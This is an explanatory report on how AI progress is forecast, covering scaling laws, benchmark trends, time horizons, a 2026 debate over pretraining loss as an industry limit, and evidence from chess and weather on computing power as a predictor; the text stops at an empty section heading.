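# Which Forecasting Models Best Predict AI Progress, and How Well Computing Power Has Served as a Predictor

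## What the forecasting models predict and how to compare them

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will first reach a given level of ability. The two broad methods are to extend statistical trends from past data and to ask experts and practised forecasters for their judgement. Trend-fitting had an early success in chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) treat this case as an exception in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They write that most earlier AI forecasts had done poorly, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating.

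No single rating of language models is accepted by everyone, so forecasters choose among several measures. Much of their disagreement is about whether the computing power that goes into a model predicts its abilities better than its release date does.

### Compute, benchmarks, the frontier and algorithmic progress

A developer trains a language model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers have used more and better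 chips and trained for longer. Inference compute is the computing that a trained model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. With more inference compute, the same model can reason for longer or make more attempts, which can raise its score.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review of forecasting methods, reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. A score cannot pass 100%, so progress on any benchmark flattens near the top even if the models keep improving at the same pace. Forecasters account for this by converting scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of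 failure. Above 50%, equal steps in log-odds correspond to smaller and smaller gains in score, so log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%.

The frontier is the best performance by any model at a given date or level of compute. Its trend can be quite different from that of average performance, because developers release many small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones.

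Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, the gain is threefold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since a base year, so after a threefold gain, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nobody knows the yearly gain precisely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an analysis of 231 models, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or close to a threefold gain a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. A later Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold,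 and suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about threefold for a related quantity, the efficiency of running trained models.

### The families of forecasting model

The simplest compute-based method plots each AI model's benchmark score against the logarithm of its training compute and fits an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the lowest and highest scores and steep in between. The forecaster then reads the predicted score for a larger amount of compute off the curve. Scaling laws are methods of the same kind. They are fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error (its loss) from its size, data or training compute.

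A date-based forecast puts release date on the horizontal axis in place of compute, so it requires no information about how a developer built the model. The date stands in for everything that has grown over the years, including compute, data, algorithms and money, and the method works as long as these together keep growing as before.

Both approaches work poorly once models near a benchmark's maximum score. A capability index addresses this by estimating one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Although the fit used neither dates nor compute, the frontier rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Forecasters extend that line to predict future capabilities.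 Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), working at the evaluation nonprofit METR, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and estimated the times for the rest. They ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The other common threshold, 80%, gives horizons four to six times shorter. They then regressed the logarithm of the 50% horizon on release date and found that the horizon doubled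 every 207 days, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. METR (2026) used newer models and more tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works on them, a misreading METR warns against in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption of the measurement, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

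Long-range compute models estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, starts from estimates of how much computing the human brain does, converts them into the compute a comparable AI would need, and projects when developers could afford it. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues object that such models assume, without demonstrating it, that brain-equivalent compute would lead to human-level ability. They also object that estimates of the brain's computing vary by orders of magnitude.

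Finally, expert judgement comes from surveys of AI researchers and from platforms such as Metaculus, which pool the forecasts of many volunteers. Forecasters can take account of a coming law, a war or a promising idea that no trend line includes. Their forecasts can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, the median predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

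### What "best" depends on

These families do not all forecast the same thing, so ranking them together would mean little. Even small differences in the target matter. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines better than humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two questions sound nearly alike. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asks that any dated forecast state its target, the variable it uses to project progress, and the rule for deciding when AI has crossed the threshold. Few informal forecasts would meet these requirements.

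The choice of what to forecast also depends on lead time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a five-year forecast of a benchmark score may no longer be useful by the time it comes due. An index or a time horizon stays useful longer, though not indefinitely. METR labels time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasts of human-level AI avoid the ceiling, but nobody can score them until the event occurs or the date passes.

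Comparing models also requires choosing a scoring rule. Forecasts of benchmark scores are usually judged by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of a miss. An RMSE of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 means a typical miss of about 8 percentage points. RMSE treats the gap between 50% and 55% as equal to the gap between 94% and 99%, though in log-odds the second is about nine times as large. For forecasts stated as probabilities, statisticians prefer proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best score on average when they report the probabilities they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Nguyen and Fithian computed 12 such measures on METR's data and found that a simplified version of METR's curve beat the original on 11 of them. Using only the twelfth would have reversed the ranking. They tested how well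 each curve describes task success in held-out data, so their results don't show how well the trend predicts future AI systems.

A forecasting model's error is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baselines are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and a straight trend, which repeats the latest rate of improvement. Suppose the frontier on some benchmark went from 28% to 50% over the past year. No change predicts 50% for next year, while a straight line predicts 72%, then 94%, then an impossible 116%. A straight line in log-odds, which is an S-curve in percentages, predicts 72%, 87% and 94%. Both lines predict 72% for the first year, so a one-year test starting from the middle of the scale could not distinguish the S-curve from the straight line. Any method that claims to explain progress should at least beat the straight line over longer periods.

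### Conditional forecasts and dated forecasts

A conditional forecast gives performance for a stated input, such as "a model trained with 10^27 FLOP will score 80%." A dated forecast gives performance at a stated time, such as "the best model in December 2028 will score 80%." To turn a conditional forecast into a dated one, a forecaster must also predict how much compute developers will use by that date and how much their methods will have improved. Errors in those predictions add to the error in the curve relating compute to performance.

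Comparisons of forecasting methods can hide the need to forecast compute before using it to predict scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports a backtest, which fits a method to older data and scores it on later data held back from the fit. The paper sorts AI models by release date into four groups, fits on the earliest group and tests on the next, then enlarges the fitting set and repeats. It uses the later models' actual compute for the compute-based curve, which is a fair test of whether compute predicts scores. But a forecaster working in real time would have had to guess the compute too, though not the release date.

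Guessing a model's training compute has also become harder because developers disclose less. In Costa's audit of 62 selected AI systems, 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private) had no public estimate of training compute. These 19 included every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. A conditional forecast for a current frontier model may therefore be impossible to check even after the model's release.

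### Why date and compute usually agree

Ho and colleagues' equations show how the compute-based and date-based families fit together. They model the log-odds of a benchmark score as the benchmark's slope times the difference between the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. In a separate step they model capability as a constant, k, times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term that rises as algorithms improve. Substituting one equation into the other, and writing the algorithmic term as a multiplier on compute, gives:

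effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

log-odds of the score = a + b × log10(effective compute)

Here a is lower for harder benchmarks, and b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The formula assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, and that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI doubts the second assumption because some innovations seem to help large training runs more than small ones.

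If training compute and the algorithmic gain each grow by a constant factor every year, the logarithm of effective compute and the log-odds each rise by a constant amount every year. The score then follows an S-curve when plotted against either time or compute, and for frontier models the two curves are the same except for the labels on the horizontal axis.

Suppose b is 0.8 and the frontier score is 50% today. (With the average k that Ho and colleagues estimated, a b of 0.8 describes a benchmark about twice as steep as WinoGrande, the commonsense test that anchors their scale.) Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18, so the log-odds rise by 0.8 × 1.18 = 0.94 a year, and the score reaches about 72% after one year and 87% after two. The exact rate of compute growth makes little difference over one year.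 The ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval, fourfold and sixfold growth, give scores of 70% and 73%.

If compute growth instead halves to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and the log-odds rise by 0.70 a year. The score then reaches about 67% after one year and 80% after two. It takes about eight months longer to reach 87%, the score otherwise expected after two years. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing at this 2.5-fold rate, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI notes that this may end within a few years.

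A date trend fitted before the slowdown would miss it and still forecast 72% and 87%. A curve based on raw training compute would forecast too large a drop when compute slows, because its slope is 1.35 per tenfold increase in compute instead of 0.8. The slope is too steep because it was fitted to years of steady growth and includes the progress that came from better algorithms.

| Years after the slowdown | Date trend's forecast | Actual score in the example | Raw-compute curve's forecast |
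|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 87% | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 94% | 89% | 83% |

After one year, each method is off by only 4 or 5 points, so a forecaster used to errors of 8 points would probably not notice any change.

Calculating the middle column requires knowing how much of past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms, which are hard to separate in the historical record because both rose together. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same past scores would imply a b of 0.55. The forecasts would be identical as long as compute kept growing fivefold a year. But if compute stopped growing, the score after two years would be 75% under the tenfold assumption and 68% under the threefold one.

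*One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives some sense of the overlap. It found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor common to many benchmarks. Among the 58 models with known compute, adjusting the scores for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3. Including compute therefore did not make the reduction larger, but the estimates are noisy enough that this is weak evidence about any particular forecast.

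Ho and colleagues got around the problem by comparing models within a family that shared the same algorithms and data, so that only compute varied. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. Their estimates of k ranged from 0.12, which implies a twentyfold efficiency gain per year, to 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain.

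## What controlled training experiments show about compute and performance

Ho and colleagues could separate the effects of compute and algorithms only where a developer had released several models built the same way. In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train such a series themselves. They keep the architecture, data source and training procedure the same, vary only the size of the models and the amount of text they read, and record the loss. They can then treat the difference in loss between a small run and a large one as the effect of scale.

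### How researchers fit a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that gave the correct token a 50% chance every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training, so that memorising the training data does not lower it.

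Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In a common design, researchers train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute and plot final loss against size. The plot is U-shaped because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. The researchers repeat this with larger amounts of compute, draw a line through the lowest points on logarithmic axes, and extend it to predict bigger runs.

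The first large study of this kind for language models was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They found that loss falls as a power law in compute, L = (C₀/C)^α, where C is training compute, C₀ is a fitted constant and α is about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. They found similar laws for model size and data.

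Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula that treats size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A and B scale the added loss from limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks as N and D grow. The published fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

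The formula led Hoffmann and colleagues to recommend spending compute differently from the 2020 paper. For ten times the budget, the 2020 paper recommended a model about five times larger, trained on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about threefold. They thought the earlier team had erred partly by using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments to the model as training goes on) for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

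They tested the advice on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. According to their fit, the same compute would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. So they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, the smaller size raises the size penalty from 0.05 to 0.08, but the extra text cuts the data penalty from 0.25 to 0.16, and the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, and its MMLU score was more than 7 percentage points higher, a large gain for such a small change in loss.

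### What later experiments kept and changed

In February 2026, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the sweep over model sizes and compute budgets. It found that for standard language models, which generate one token at a time, the lowest achievable loss and the best model size both still followed approximate power laws in compute.

The formula's constants have held up less well. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted those data poorly, and the new estimate of E, the floor on loss, was 1.82 instead of 1.69. This difference matters a great deal for long extrapolations. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the floor under the original constants and about 0.16 above it under the new ones, so the reanalysis cut the estimated room for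 improvement by more than a third.

Developers have also moved away from the Chinchilla recipe because its formula omits the cost of running a model after training. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which matters when a popular model answers an enormous number of queries. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives Meta's Llama series as an example of models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times as many per parameter as Chinchilla. Good text is also finite, and the formula counts every token as new. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, reports that the value of repeated text decays rapidly. Two runs with equal compute can therefore end at different losses, which makes it harder to forecast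 from compute alone.

### Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller models

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to smaller models trained with the same methods. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, the company predicted its final loss without using any partial results from the run. The prediction was very close, even though the smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

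OpenAI also predicted a measure closer to practical skill, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It based this prediction on smaller models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, compared with one ten-thousandth for the loss prediction. The company registered its predictions before training finished. It fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself, and kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and charted the result for one group of 23 problems, where the prediction was accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

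This was a real forecast across three to four orders of magnitude of compute, and few methods in this field have a comparable result. But OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and it disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example is a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did very well.

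### Why a good forecast of loss can give a bad forecast of scores

Most people want to know about a model's downstream performance, which is how well it does tasks such as fixing a bug or answering a medical question. Predicting downstream scores from loss is the weakest part of the method.

Test scores can be hard to extrapolate partly because of how they are calculated. Suppose a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, and a model gets each token right independently. At 70% accuracy per token, the model would get 3% of the answers right. At 80% it would get 11%, at 90% it would get 35%, and at 95% it would get 60%. Gradual improvement in per-token accuracy therefore produces a steep rise in the score. A researcher who had tested only the smallest models would see scores near zero and have little to extrapolate from.

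Scoring multiple-choice tests creates a subtler problem by weakening the relationship between performance and compute, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described in the 2024 paper *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked compute at each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score. The log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute well. The relationship weakened when they compared that probability with the probabilities of the other listed answers, and weakened again when they reduced the comparison to right or wrong.

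Accuracy is hard to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20%, which reduces its loss on that answer from 2.3 to 1.6, a big improvement. If the probability of the most tempting wrong option also rises from 8% to 22%, the model goes from answering the question correctly to getting it wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which a scaling law for loss does not describe.

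In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Scores are easier to forecast when they lie near a straight line plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, but this was true of only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, stayed flat before a sudden improvement, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

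The 39% figure probably overstates the problem for frontier models. Gadre and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and a task may show no trend among small models because it is too hard for all of them. Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across the small range of losses in another research group's models, but did show one across the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' models.

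It is harder to explain away their finding that the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models trained on different data. Researchers have to compare such models by their losses on a common text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on one called C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

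### Three ways to improve the forecast

One remedy is to use a finer metric than right or wrong. OpenAI did this when it fitted the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, and in the ten-token example a researcher could track accuracy per token, which rises smoothly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. A forecaster who wants to know how many bugs a model will fix also still has to convert the log-probability back into a success rate.

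Another option is to average over many tasks, so that the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel. Gadre and colleagues did this with their own models, and experiments that took a twentieth of the compute predicted the average error of two larger runs well. Lourie and colleagues later studied largely the same data and found most individual tasks irregular. However, Gadre and colleagues averaged over only 17 of the 46 tasks, which they selected because small models already did clearly better than chance on them. Averaging works best for abilities that have started to appear and gives little warning of new ones.

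In a two-stage fit, the forecaster first predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to a particular benchmark, then fits a separate curve from that loss to accuracy. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used this method in 2024 to predict the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from small models that took 1% as much compute to train. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others, which were often the tasks with the noisiest scores.

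Meta used a two-stage fit to predict how its largest Llama 3 model would score on a set of school science questions. The small runs used at most 10^22 FLOP and the final model used 3.8 × 10^25, almost 4,000 times as much, yet the forecast was only slightly too low. Meta included its older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small runs, when it fitted the curve from loss to accuracy, so it did not have to predict high scores from low scores alone.

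All three remedies assume that the large model comes from the same recipe as the small ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues on which parts of the recipe matter most. They found that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss had about the same abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens).

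### The 2026 dispute over loss as a yardstick

In November 2026 this technical question became a policy dispute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of how advanced AI models are. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki's essay does not specify where the first limit should be.

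To support the proposal, OpenAI published losses for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The published losses do not reflect what the model gains from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and developers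 reward success.

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows some of the figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
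| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss fell by 0.002. It rose another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while the loss fell by 0.141, about 70 times as much. No fixed conversion from loss to capability could fit both changes. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

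Pachocki's measure fares better in comparisons within one company over a few months. 机器之心 gives the loss and the index for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher index. But Anthropic was presumably improving its reinforcement learning over the same months, so some of this agreement may not be due to loss.

The sudden drop in OpenAI's losses puzzles both sides, since capability indices did not speed up nearly as much. The drop may be partly an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a loss measured per token.

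In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation. In this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it previously couldn't. If so, the steep part of the line shows OpenAI clearing a backlog, and it would be a mistake to extend that slope far into the future.

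METR's researchers suggested another explanation on 5 December, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models may differ in how well they use a long output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model taking a benchmark can often reason over thousands of tokens before it answers. A model could therefore get much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it has had less review than METR's usual reports.

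Pachocki concedes several of these weaknesses in his essay, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). He accepts that methods applied after pretraining can greatly improve a model without lowering its perplexity. He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a body of text, and that small reductions near that floor might bring large gains in ability. That floor is the E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Its value was uncertain even for experiments whose data other researchers could reconstruct, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate it for the company's private code.

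Kaplan also warns that loss would become less informative once developers had a reason to keep it high. They could produce an equally good product with a worse loss by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or by adding other goals to the training objective. Loss may therefore be most useful to forecasters while no one enforces a limit on it.

### Cause within a recipe, progress between recipes

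Controlled experiments are the best evidence that compute causes improvement rather than just rising alongside it. They also show how large the effect is under a given training recipe. For a developer about to scale up a recipe it has tested on small models, a scaling law is a better guide than any trend in release dates. The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts worked across compute gaps of a thousandfold or more, far more than frontier training compute grows in a year.

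Forecasting is harder for people outside a developer, because the constants depend on the training recipe and developers keep changing it. Sam McCandlish, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025, is at least five times as high. A forecaster who placed every developer's models on one compute curve would have made a serious error by ranking those Claude models below Grok 4.

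Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says now accounts for most of the growth in capabilities. As a result, he considers total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than its loss. He still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The compute used in a single training run may therefore be becoming a less useful predictor, while a company's total compute keeps much of its importance.

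Researchers can measure how much compute a newer training recipe saves over an older one by using each to train models of several sizes. They can't run this experiment on recipes that haven't been invented yet, so a forecast for 2028 needs an estimate of how quickly recipes improve, which forecasters have to get from the historical record.

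## How much past improvement computing power explains

Researchers measure how quickly training methods have improved by estimating how much of past progress came from extra compute and attributing the rest to better methods. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way, as the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. Researchers don't observe the effect of better methods directly, so if they overestimate the effect of compute, they underestimate the effect of methods.

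### Chess, Go, weather forecasts, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on five uses of computers. For most of these uses, computing power means the speed of the machine while it plays a game or makes a forecast, which is closer to inference compute than to training compute. For each use, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

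| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

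Elo is the rating system for chess players. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should win about 80% of the available points.

In all five fields, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. In chess, this is because looking further ahead multiplies the positions a program must examine. If each side has ten possible moves, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead, so each extra move takes ten times the computing power. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a chess program needs about 13,000 times the computing power to gain 1,000 points. Weather models have a similar problem, because doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the computing power.

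This means that performance rises at a steady rate only while computing power grows by a steady percentage. The computing power of chess programs grew 38% a year. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that growth predicts a gain of 34 points a year, and the actual gain was 37.6.

The evidence is thinner for proteins and oil. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing figures from only five. They had planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and they distrusted the records of the third. They also removed the time trend from BP's results, since drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. The 85% is a share of what remained.

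### The modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Thompson and colleagues also cite an experiment that seems to contradict their chess result. It found that a modern chess program running on a 486, a desktop processor from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore have produced the milestone without a supercomputer, several years before Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second. Another experiment they cite found that old chess programs play much better on modern hardware, so both software and hardware improve play.

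Computing power can explain 88% of the variation even though software matters so much, because it is the only explanatory variable in the regression. Programs of each era ran on the hardware of that era, so software and hardware improved together, and the estimated effect of computing power includes the effect of better software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Computing power is also closely correlated with time. In their data, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power used for chess and 98% of that used for weather forecasting.

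Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using changes instead of levels, to test whether larger jumps in computing power accompanied larger jumps in performance. In chess, the effect fell from 242 Elo points to 93, and the share of variation explained fell from 88% to 3%. The relationship weakened less in Go, where the effect was 209 points and the share explained was 24%. BP's effect roughly halved, and in weather forecasting only the three-day forecasts still showed a statistically significant effect.

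The smaller chess figure, 93 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, is probably too low. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test counts only immediate effects, but programmers may need years to exploit new hardware. Errors in the data also distort changes more than levels. The choice of figure greatly affects how much of the improvement computing power explains. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs gained about 2,300 Elo points while their computing power rose roughly a hundred-million-fold, or eight tenfold steps. Computing power accounts for about 83% of that gain at 242 points a step, 69% at the 200 points that Deep Blue's engineers expected from faster hardware, and 32% at 93 points.

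Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineering tests rather than on the regression. The US weather agency, for instance, runs a weather model for two hours instead of one to see whether the forecast improves, and uses such tests to justify buying a faster computer. These tests are good evidence that computing power improves weather forecasts, but they don't establish what share of past improvement it explains. Forecasters also didn't need to know that share, since Russell and Norvig's successful chess prediction did not use computing power as a predictor.

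### Language models from 2012 to 2023

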